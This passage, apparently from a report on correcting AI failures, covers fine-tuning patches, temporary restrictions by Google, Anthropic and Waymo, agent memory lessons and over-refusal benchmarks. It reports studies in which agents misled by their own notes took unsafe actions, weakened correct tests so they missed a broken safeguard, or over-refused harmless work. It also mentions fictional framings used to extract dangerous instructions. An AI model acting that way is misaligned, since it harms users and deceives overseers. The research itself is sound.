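The researchers gave each model prompts that often provoke toxic language and measured the share that led to at least one toxic response in 25 attempts. The patch reduced this share from 99% to 12.5% for Llama 2 and from 98% to 46% for Llama 3. A written instruction to generate safe responses reduced it only to 83% for Llama 2 and 89% for Llama 3. The patches also worked on a second set of prompts not used in training.

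A deployed model will need more than one correction over time, and these patches interfered with one another. In another experiment, the researchers tried to correct both toxic language and gender bias in Llama 2. They measured bias partly by the share of sentences containing words such as "he" or "she".

| Patch | Prompts with a toxic response | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
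| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Average of separate toxicity and bias patches | 100% | 60% |
| Toxicity patch, then a new bias patch beside it | 83% | 15% |
| One patch, trained on toxicity and then on bias | 58% | 9% |
| The same, with toxicity examples mixed into the second stage | 58% | 3% |

Every combination undid some or all of the first correction. Mixing in the old examples made the text more fluent but did not lower the share of it that was toxic. A company should therefore test each new patch against all the failures it has corrected before.

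Stephan and colleagues got better results with C3PO. They combined ten pairs of corrections by adding together the weight changes in each pair, and lost almost nothing. But those corrections were milder, and the training for each one had also taught the model to leave other behaviour unchanged.

The bias patch alone seemed to remove toxic language completely, but a model may produce nothing toxic if it writes badly enough. Arif and colleagues warn against taking the result as a success, because the quality of the text also fell sharply.

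They also trained patches that restored refusals of harmful requests, and these worked about as well as the safer model. They checked that the patched models still wrote fluently, but that check can miss needless refusals, which can also be fluent. Since these patches are trained on refusals, a company that uses them should add matched harmless requests to the training and then count how often the patched model refuses similar harmless requests.

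### Restrictions while the patch is not ready

A good patch can take weeks or months, so the company has to decide what the system should be allowed to do until then. Google, Anthropic and Waymo each chose a broad temporary restriction.

In February 2024, Google launched a feature that let its Gemini app create images of people, and switched it off within three weeks. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. This suits a general request for football players, but the tuning also affected requests for a specific type of person or historical setting, where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts.

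Both faults were in a sense over-reactions, because Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators and the corrections applied too broadly. Making the model less cautious would have dealt with the refusals but not with the inaccurate pictures, so Google had no simple adjustment to make. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return in stages, starting in English with some groups of users. By then, it had improved its test sets and had asked testers to try to provoke failures.

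Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, to guard against a danger it had foreseen rather than in response to an incident. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, in the company's tests, the model could have given significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful and useful requests are hard to tell apart in biology. For example, researchers have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

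When the classifier blocked a request, the user got an answer from Opus 5, a model with weaker abilities in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company knew that many harmless requests would trigger fallbacks, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt, and retrained the classifier on new data. Users can now get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

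Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, and readers can't work one out from the 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier blocked all of 10,000 biology requests, ten of which were dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. Fallbacks drop by 85% whether the new classifier catches all ten dangerous requests or blocks 1,500 requests at random and misses eight or nine of the ten.

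Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, paused freeway rides and recalled its cars after repeated failures. The Washington Times (2026) reports that six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix in April 2026, and that seven more drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all its driverless cars had new software by 29 June. Freeway rides resumed later that year.

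According to the recall notice, the cars may have failed because they put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, because they didn't recognise the construction zones, or both. These faults need different fixes. Better cone detection won't help a car that sees the cones but swerves past them to avoid a truck. Waymo could tell the two faults apart by testing cars at closures with no other hazard nearby.

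On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

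The June patch had therefore done too little. Waymo later recalled 4,488 cars because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo's filing contained no final remedy.

| | Gemini | Fable 5 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the restriction | inaccurate images and needless refusals | a foreseen danger, with no single incident behind it | repeated entries into closed freeway lanes |
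| What stopped | all images of people | almost all biology answers from Fable 5 | all driverless freeway rides |
| What continued | the rest of the app | other subjects, and biology answers from a weaker model | city rides |
| Narrowing | staged return after about six months | about 85% fewer fallbacks after two months | none by the end of November 2026 |

### When a broad restriction is proportionate

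All three restrictions covered far more than the dangerous cases. Most freeway driving involves no construction zone, and most biology questions have nothing to do with weapons. But a rule that forbids only the dangerous cases works only if the system can detect them. A ban on entering closed lanes would have depended on the cars recognising closed lanes, which they may have failed to do. Cars can detect much more reliably whether they are on a freeway.

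The hosting company's agent has the same limitation on the day after its accident. It can't yet tell live data from unused data, but it can recognise when it is about to delete something. A temporary restriction should therefore cover the narrowest category of actions that the system can reliably recognise. For the agent, that category is deleting and overwriting data, so it can keep installing updates and answering customers.

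A restriction also has to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose the agent makes 50 deletions a day. Each saves $10, and destroying a live database costs $100,000. After the accident, the company estimates the risk at 1 in 2,000 per deletion. The expected loss is then $50 per deletion, so a complete ban saves the company about $2,000 a day. Once the agent has learned to check for live data, the risk for folders that pass the check may fall to 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then $1 per deletion, and the same ban costs the company about $450 a day.

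By this reasoning, Waymo was right to stop freeway rides after the second round of failures, because closed lanes may have workers in them and the company knew its first patch had not worked. Stopping every ride would have been harder to justify. Passengers who switched to human-driven cars might have been less safe, since Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. But that figure covers driving in general and shows little about how the cars behave at closures. City rides also carry a related risk. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which officers also use on city streets.

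The case for Anthropic's block is strong if the realistic alternative was to withhold the model from everyone. Blocking one subject was the narrower restriction, and the weaker model's answers made up for some of what users lost. To decide how long the block should last, one would need to know how often dangerous requests arrive and how many of them each version of the classifier misses, as well as how large the danger is.

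Google faced a much smaller harm, mainly offence and embarrassment, but it also gave up little by briefly pausing one feature. The case for the pause weakened as it went on, because users missed out on more harmless pictures each month.

### What should trigger the narrowing

When the company restricts a model, it should decide what evidence will end the restriction. A review date alone is not enough, because the fault may still be there on that date. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California will require Waymo to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes, among other conditions.

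The evidence has to come from situations like the one that caused the failure. A million miles on open freeways would show almost nothing about closed lanes. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. It can run these tests in simulation, on closed tracks, or on freeways with a specialist ready to take over. The closures should differ in their signs, cones, lighting and traffic, because repeating one closure 3,000 times would show little about how the cars handle others.

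A restriction can also prevent a developer from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it, as avoidance does in the hot stove effect. Waymo's supervised tests avoid this problem. Anthropic could run a new classifier alongside the old one, without letting it decide anything, and examine the requests they classify differently. The hosting company could have its agent propose deletions for an engineer to approve, then count how many proposals were correct.

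Users can supply evidence too, but only if they know that a restriction has affected them. Fable 5's biology fallbacks were visible, but at launch the model also had a hidden restriction that weakened its answers to some requests about AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised after protests from researchers and decided to make this restriction visible. Hidden restrictions are unfair to users, and they also make false alarms hard to find, because someone who gets a poor answer has no reason to report a block.

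The company can lift a restriction in stages, reopening each part when its estimated risk falls below the threshold, as Anthropic did when it allowed questions about symptoms but kept virology blocked. For the agent, the company might start with log files that no program has opened for a month and end with customers' databases. Restoring access by groups of users, as Google did, limits how many people a remaining fault can affect but does not put the safest requests first.

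Before lifting any part of the restriction, the company should measure how many dangerous cases the new version misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. It should also decide in advance when to restore the restriction. If the agent deletes even one live database, that should be enough, because the estimate of 1 in 100,000 would then look far too low.

A patch that fails after release also shows that the company's tests were not good enough. Whatever tests Waymo's June software passed did not predict the entries in November, so passing them again would be weak evidence that the next version is safe. Waymo should add the Route 101 closure and many variants of it to its tests, and check first that the June software fails them.

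## Lessons that agents write into their own memory

A patch can take weeks, but many agents can change their behavior within minutes, without any change to the model's weights, by writing themselves a note. When a task ends, the software around the model gives the model a record of its actions and the outcome, and prompts it to write down anything worth remembering. The software stores this text and adds it to the prompt for every later task, or only for tasks that resemble the old one. The model then treats the note much like an instruction.

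Writing lessons into memory seems well suited to severe mistakes, since one failure is enough to produce a lesson, and an engineer can read and delete it. But the model has to guess from a single case what went wrong, and often nobody tests the guess before the agent acts on it. After losing shop_2023, the hosting company's agent might write that it should check whether a program is using a folder, or it might write that old folders are dangerous.

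### How a note loses its scope

An agent can get the scope of a lesson wrong when it writes a note, and again when it later reads the note. "Never delete old folders" is too broad as written. But even a careful note about live databases can lead the agent, a month later, to refuse to clear logs that no program has opened for a year.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define the two errors using three sets of situations:

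- S(H), where the experience H justifies the lesson
- S(m), where the note m applies as written
- A(m), where the agent actually acts on the note

The agent writes a note too broadly if S(m) contains situations outside S(H), and reads it too broadly if A(m) contains situations outside both S(m) and S(H). A note can also be too narrow, like the rule that spares only shop_2023, but Liang and colleagues studied only lessons that were written or read too broadly.

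The experiments began with conversations in which nobody did anything wrong. In one, a user gave an agent a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it read the note and worked on a simulated task with much higher stakes, where checking the details would reveal a reason to ask the user first. Other experiments began with other harmless requests.

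| What led to the note | What the agent did later | Without memory | With its note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tired of confirming small chores | took unsafe actions in everyday high-stakes tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | under 1% | 79% |
| A user who wanted kindness after a painful event | missed errors in the user's mathematics (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 22% | 29% |
| A user let down by uncritical feedback | claimed to find flaws in sound arguments (Claude Opus 4.7) | about 1% | 60% |
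| Ten proper repairs of outdated software tests | weakened correct tests so that they missed a broken safeguard (Claude Sonnet 5) | 3% | 82% |

The situation in the third row comes closest to learning from a mistake. Users there described a setback, such as a failed exam, after someone's feedback had missed errors. The agents over-reacted by criticising good work. Four of the five models tested claimed to find flaws in nearly half or more of 40 sound arguments.

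The researchers also gave agents the full transcript of the earlier conversation instead of a note, to separate errors in writing a memory from errors in reading it. A transcript can't be broader than the experience it records, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. In the experiments on unsafe actions, two Claude models acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of trials with transcripts, and usually more often with their own notes, so both kinds of error matter. In the software tests, notes did more harm than transcripts for all five models. Sonnet 5 weakened under 1% of the correct tests after reading transcripts, but Sonnet 4.6 weakened 45% of them, compared with 11% without memory.

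A separate check of 599 notes about confirmation found that 93% stated broader permission than the user had given the agent. But the breadth of the notes did not reliably predict how often agents acted unsafely. A company therefore has to watch what its agent does with its notes, because it can't judge them just by reading them.

Liang and colleagues designed every later task so that the note should not apply to it. Their figures therefore measure how agents behave on such tasks, but not how often such tasks come up in ordinary work.

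### A lesson from bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, studied notes that agents write after a failure, using failures from which there was nothing to learn. The experiment had 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools for each task that differed only in reliability. A log of 180 to 365 earlier runs per tool showed that the better tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. For each task, the experiment had three steps:

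1. Nakayashiki scripted a run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error.
2. A language model read this run and wrote a lesson from it. Its instructions came from ReasoningBank, a memory system that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025, which uses one set of instructions after a success and another after a failure.
3. A new session of the same model read the log, the result of the last run and one note, then chose which tool to use first in the next run.

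In one task, the better tool had worked 210 times out of 240 and the worse one 145 times out of 240. One more failure by the better tool should hardly matter, because it would only lower that tool's success rate from 87.5% to 87.1%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in total. After the better tool failed by chance, they chose the worse one in 11.6% of next runs if they had read the lesson from that failure. The rate was only 0.4% if they had read an irrelevant note, and the same if they had read a lesson from a success. In every case, the models had the same log and knew about the same failure.

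The main measure is how much more the outcome of the last run affected the choice with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. After a success, the models chose the worse tool 0.1% of the time with either note, so the effect is

(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points,

or 0.112. The lesson had almost no effect unless the last run had failed. When Nakayashiki paired the same lesson with a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

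Good luck misled the agents much less than bad luck did. After the worse tool happened to succeed, they chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. People judge decisions by their outcomes after both good and bad luck, but these agents mostly over-reacted to bad luck.

In half of the tasks, the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events, so switching tools was a mistake. The effect was 0.042 in these tasks and 0.181 in the others. In the others, switching isn't clearly wrong, because a recent failure could be a sign of a lasting fault. But the models with the irrelevant note had every observation in the lesson and could have drawn the same conclusion, and they almost never did. The two halves used different tasks, so the difference in effect is only suggestive.

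Some of the notes show how the lesson went wrong. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other tool *in the same run*. The advice was sensible and correctly limited to a single run, but the model misread it in the next run and skipped the better tool altogether because it had "just failed". In another task, Grok 4.7 wrote that a tool's past success rate was only a weak reason to choose it. That note was itself wrong, because the success rate was the best evidence available.

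These were ordinary failures whose only consequence was that someone had to repeat the run by hand, so the experiment can't show how models would write or read lessons after a severe mistake. But even a severe failure wouldn't justify the switch if failures are independent and equally harmful with either tool, because the more reliable tool would still be better. An agent that overreacts to a disaster by giving up that tool can make another disaster more likely. In the example with 240 runs, switching would raise the chance of another failure from 12.5% to 39.6%.

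### Changing the instructions for writing lessons

After a failed run, ReasoningBank's instructions tell the model to work out why it failed and how to prevent that next time. This assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two changes. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend something different only if it was unsound. Baron and Hershey suggested the same kind of review for people. The second used one set of instructions after both successes and failures, and invited the model to state when nothing needed to change.

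The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
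| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral. The second helped more, but it changed two things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Each model read only its own lessons, so a model that did well may have written better lessons or made better use of them.

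Checking the notes for bad advice would not have identified the models at risk. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures but never chose it, while Grok never named it but chose it 10.5% of the time. Testing whether a model obeys a suspicious note would also have missed some of them. When Nakayashiki planted a note with an unexplained order to use the worse tool, Grok and Kimi almost always ignored it, yet both followed their own misleading lessons.

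The new instructions could make a model under-react to a failure that contains a lesson, because Nakayashiki tested them only on failures that contained none. After the loss of shop_2023, a model that is allowed to change nothing might decide that the folder had looked unused and the agent was unlucky. The company would also need to test the instructions on real faults, such as a tool that has stopped working.

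### Testing a lesson before keeping it

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose *falsification-gated self-evolution*, in which an agent treats each lesson as a hypothesis that it must try to refute before storing it. The agent writes down when the lesson applies (its precondition), what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check the outcome. The check is a *verifier*, usually a program that scores the result of a task between 0 and 1.

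The agent then adopts the lesson temporarily and attempts three groups of test cases, both with the lesson and without it. It calculates:

- G, the average gain in score on 8 cases where the lesson should help
- F, the share of 16 counterexamples on which the lesson lowers the score or the expected result doesn't happen
- D, the average loss in score on 16 tasks that the agent could already do

It keeps the lesson only if

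G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01.

If a lesson helps but fails on counterexamples that a narrower precondition would exclude, the agent may narrow the lesson once and retest it. In one case, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. The rule failed on 3 of 16 counterexamples, including some where the user wanted a second event or only a different reminder. The agent narrowed the rule to cases where exactly one event matched and the user wanted to change its time. The new rule passed all 16, although its gain fell from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

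Tang and colleagues compared the method with ACE, which keeps a growing set of written advice without such tests. Using the same language model, agents with the gate completed 78.8% of tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, compared with 68.2% for agents with ACE. In a wider evaluation, 3.6% of the lessons that passed the gate were harmful, compared with 7.9% of the lessons ACE kept. When the gate ran without the counterexamples, its share of harmful lessons rose to 10.6%.

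The gate depends heavily on the verifier. When the researchers replaced the programs that checked results with a language model's judgement, the share of harmful lessons rose to 9.4%, higher than ACE's. Many real tasks have no program that can check whether the agent did well. Even with a good verifier, the tests cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to generate.

Sixteen counterexamples is also a small sample. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, which is too high for the default rule, so a lesson has to pass all 16. But a lesson that fails 17% of the time would still do that about once in 20 tries. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the agent would need 59 counterexamples without a failure. The lessons kept in one reported run failed 1.28% of their counterexamples on average. Under the default rule that average would be zero, so the run probably used more counterexamples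 or a looser limit.

### The gate and the lost database

The hosting company could build such a gate with copies of its servers and reuse the cases it wrote for its patch. Harmful variants such as clinic_2022 would be the cases where the lesson should help, and benign neighbours such as unused logs would be the counterexamples. The tasks that the agent could already do would come from its past clean-ups.

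| Proposed lesson | Live databases | Unused folders | Past clean-ups | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete shop_2023 | no gain | no harm | no harm | reject |
| Never delete anything | large gain | fails | heavy loss | reject |
| Check whether a program is using the data | large gain | passes | no harm | keep |

The verifier would compare each server before and after the agent's cleanup. If it counted only the live databases that survived, the rule "never delete anything" would get a perfect score, and the gate would approve an over-reaction. The verifier also has to count the unused folders the agent cleared and the backups it left alone, since a check for live data doesn't protect backups.

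The score should also reflect how much harm each failure does. If a lost database and an uncleared folder each count as one failed task, a lesson could pass because the agent clears many more folders, even if it occasionally loses a customer's data. The default limit on failures is far too loose for lost databases. The company could accept a few needless refusals but reject the lesson if any database is lost, and keep its temporary restriction on deletions until the lesson has passed.

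### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose storing no lessons at all. They argue that a wrong rule can return after it is deleted, because the mistakes the agent made while following it remain in the task record, and the agent can derive the same rule from that record again. In most of the settings they examined, rules derived from such records were more often associated with failure, but this correlation doesn't prove that the errors were passed on.

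The Anti-Persistence method keeps only records of what the agent did and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the agent normally looks up to five similar records. It can use them as they are, extract useful actions or a plan from the successes, or derive warnings from the failures. It chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, the agent discards the advice and keeps the new record.

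The researchers tested three language models on simulated housework, online shopping and school science. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

| What the agent stores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Records alone | 53.5% |
| Rules alone | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |

A more direct test kept the advice the same and changed only whether the agent stored it afterwards. Agents did better in all four settings when they discarded it. A Llama model doing housework succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it stored it. The gap was much smaller for a Qwen model on the same tasks, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the advice and 92.7% when it stored it.

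Stored rules did help in some cases. A Gemma model completed 56.3% of the science tasks with both records and rules and 54.1% with Anti-Persistence, but the results varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much. In another test, rules known to be correct raised a Qwen model's success on 30 app tasks from 23% to 40%, while incorrect rules lowered it by one task, to 20%. Having a stronger model screen new rules also raised the success of an agent that stored only rules on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

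These results are evidence against storing untested rules. They don't show whether rules that have passed a gate are worth keeping, because Wang and colleagues did not test Tang and colleagues' method. The experiments by Liang and colleagues also show that agents can still apply a lesson outside its scope when they store raw records, although raw records usually did less harm than notes.

Discarding rules is riskier when the lesson comes from one severe mistake. The record of shop_2023 would be one among thousands of routine clean-ups. If the agent learned only from its successes, it would not look at the accident, and even a search of all its records might return five successful clean-ups instead. The lesson could disappear much as a crash disappears from a replay buffer. The company would have to make sure the agent always retrieves the record of the accident before a deletion.

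### Linking a lesson to its source

The agent can also store the lesson together with the record behind it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, first looked at why memory makes agents fail. They collected 355 failures by agents with various kinds of memory, on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged that the agent had followed a stored item in 184 of them. Of those 184 items, 70 were wrong, 41 didn't apply to the task, and the agent misused 45. In the other 28 cases, the agent had overlooked a better item.

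The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the task it came from. The agent should open the summary and record if the lesson came from a failure, lacks a needed detail or conflicts with another lesson. Across eight sets of tasks, agents scored 90.2 on average with WikiTrace, 87.0 with the same lessons but no access to the records, and 79.5 with no memory.

The researchers also counted how often agents failed tasks they usually solved without memory. The rate was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the lessons alone. It was 9.7% when the agent was run again without memory, so an agent can fail a task it solved before even if no bad lesson caused the failure.

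WikiTrace lets the agent decide when to open a record, and in the simulated text worlds the agent did so in only 22% of runs on easy tasks. Deleting a folder with an old name would also seem easy, so the agent might not open the record first. For irreversible actions, the hosting company could have its software open the record automatically. The agent would then see that it had once deleted a folder without checking for open connections, even if its note was only a reminder to be careful with old folders.

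## Testing for under-reaction and over-reaction

Whether the hosting company retrains its agent or lets the agent write itself a note, the company has to test the correction by measuring both how often the agent still makes the mistake and how often it now avoids harmless work.

### Two patches that stop the same harm

Suppose a language model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and its developers try two patches. Both raise refusals of harmful requests to 95%, but patch A also raises refusals of harmless requests to 20%, while patch B leaves them at 5%. A test with only harmful requests would not reveal this difference.

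*Signal detection theory* gives a way to describe the difference. It assumes that each request arouses some level of suspicion in the model, which refuses if the level is above a threshold. Suspicion varies along a bell-shaped curve for harmless requests and along another, with a higher average, for harmful ones. Two numbers then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. d′ is the distance between the two averages, and it measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a lower c means the model refuses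 more readily.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Patch A | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Patch B | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

Patch A only shifts the threshold, while patch B makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Both patches lower c, but with patch B the model refuses no more harmless requests than before. Patch B lowers c because it makes the model more suspicious of harmful requests, which raises the midpoint from which c is measured. A lower c alone therefore doesn't prove over-reaction.

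We also can't tell from d′ alone whether a patch is worth having. Suppose ten in every 10,000 requests are harmful, and Patch A stops 1.5 more harmful requests on average but refuses about 1,500 more harmless ones. The patch is worth having only if answering a harmful request does at least 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, produced both kinds of change in Olmo 3, an open model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They did not retrain the model, but fixed the first words of each response. When responses began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse safe and unsafe requests alike. When they began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it refused more selectively, and only 0.2% of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful. Developers often use written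 instructions to make a model safer, but *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that these mostly move the threshold for refusing.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the formulas to acting rather than refusing, so a positive c there means caution. Small changes in d′ mean little. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers told models that either 20% or 80% of a set of texts came from AI. In theory, this should move only the threshold. The threshold did move in most comparisons, but d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

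A perfect score causes another problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a standard correction of adding half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. A model that refuses 50 of 50 harmful requests then gets a z of 2.33, and one that refuses 500 of 500 gets 3.09, so developers should compare patches on the same number of cases.

### Building matched requests

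To measure F fairly, testers need harmless requests that a badly corrected model might refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with two meanings, some name a harmless target, and some are about games or fictional people. The researchers then made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike and get one of them wrong.

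XSTest is now so easy that it no longer separates good models from very good ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts (one to seven of 250). The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A company that reported only its XSTest result would make over-refusal look solved.

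*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the test, so that it could be much larger. One model wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time had refused. The test also has 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. These models, which are now old, differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing.

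The hard set may contain some prompts that models are right to refuse. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed the vote could be harmful. That would be about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard set. Because the hard set was chosen from prompts that models refuse, it probably includes many of them.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., October 2025) presents one test of single prompts and another of longer conversations. The single-prompt test has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and marks the words most likely to cause a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. The paper's text gives a rate of 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but the rates it reports for the separate kinds of prompt average 27.4%.

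DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 also refused fewer unsafe prompts (81% and 84%) than Qwen2-VL (91%). The formula for d′ gives about 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.6 for Llama 3.3, but only 1.9 for Qwen2-VL, or 1.2 with the higher figure from the text. This suggests that Qwen2-VL didn't just have a lower threshold for refusing, but was also worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

The conversation test has 30 scenarios, such as a game or a translation job, with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, though many would be unsafe on their own. Even DeepSeek-R1 fully answered only a little over 60% on average, and Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. Some of these refusals are debatable, because people also invent fictional settings to get dangerous instructions out of a model.

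### What a refusal count misses

A model can fail a user without refusing. If the hosting company's customer asks how to delete an old database, the model might explain at length that deletion is risky and never give the command. Röttger and colleagues have a separate category for partial refusals, such as a warning against "killing time" at an airport followed by ways to do it. But they count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, so a vague or watered-down answer can still pass. A better test checks whether the user got what they needed, as Kim and Kim's judge did.

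Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases, as Xue and colleagues did, can give too high or too low a total. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a phrase search found refusals in 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses, while judges who considered the whole response found 20.9%, because the model often opened with an apology and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%, because the model refused in a conversational style.

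Sometimes a separate program blocks a request before the model can respond, and retraining the model can't prevent that. On OR-Bench's hard set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

The wording around a request can influence a refusal more than the request itself. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on the same biology prompts in five framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the prompts in four framings and 86.7% in the fifth. A test with a single framing could have missed this.

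### Testing the neighbourhood of one failure

These tests measure a model's caution in general. After a severe mistake, a company needs to know how a patch changed the model's behavior in cases close to that mistake. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, October 2026) tests this.

They began with actual failures, because a model that already refuses a request doesn't need a patch for it. From 37 public collections, they selected 15,314 harmful prompts and gave them to eight open models. A classifier called WildGuard picked out 6,380 responses that gave harmful help. Another language model compared these in pairs to rank how harmful they were, and the researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand. They kept 50 per model, for a total of 400 confirmed failures.

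A second part, PatchBench-Local, surrounds each failure with 29 new prompts written by a language model:

- **19 harmful variants:** ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with capital and small letters swapped.
- **10 benign neighbours:** five with the same structure but a harmless aim, and five that use the dangerous words in a harmless way.

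The *Harmful Neighbour Correction Score* is the share of the original prompt and its 19 variants that the patched model refuses. The *Benign Neighbour Preservation Score* is the share of the ten benign neighbours that the model doesn't refuse. A low correction score indicates under-reaction, and a low preservation score indicates over-reaction.

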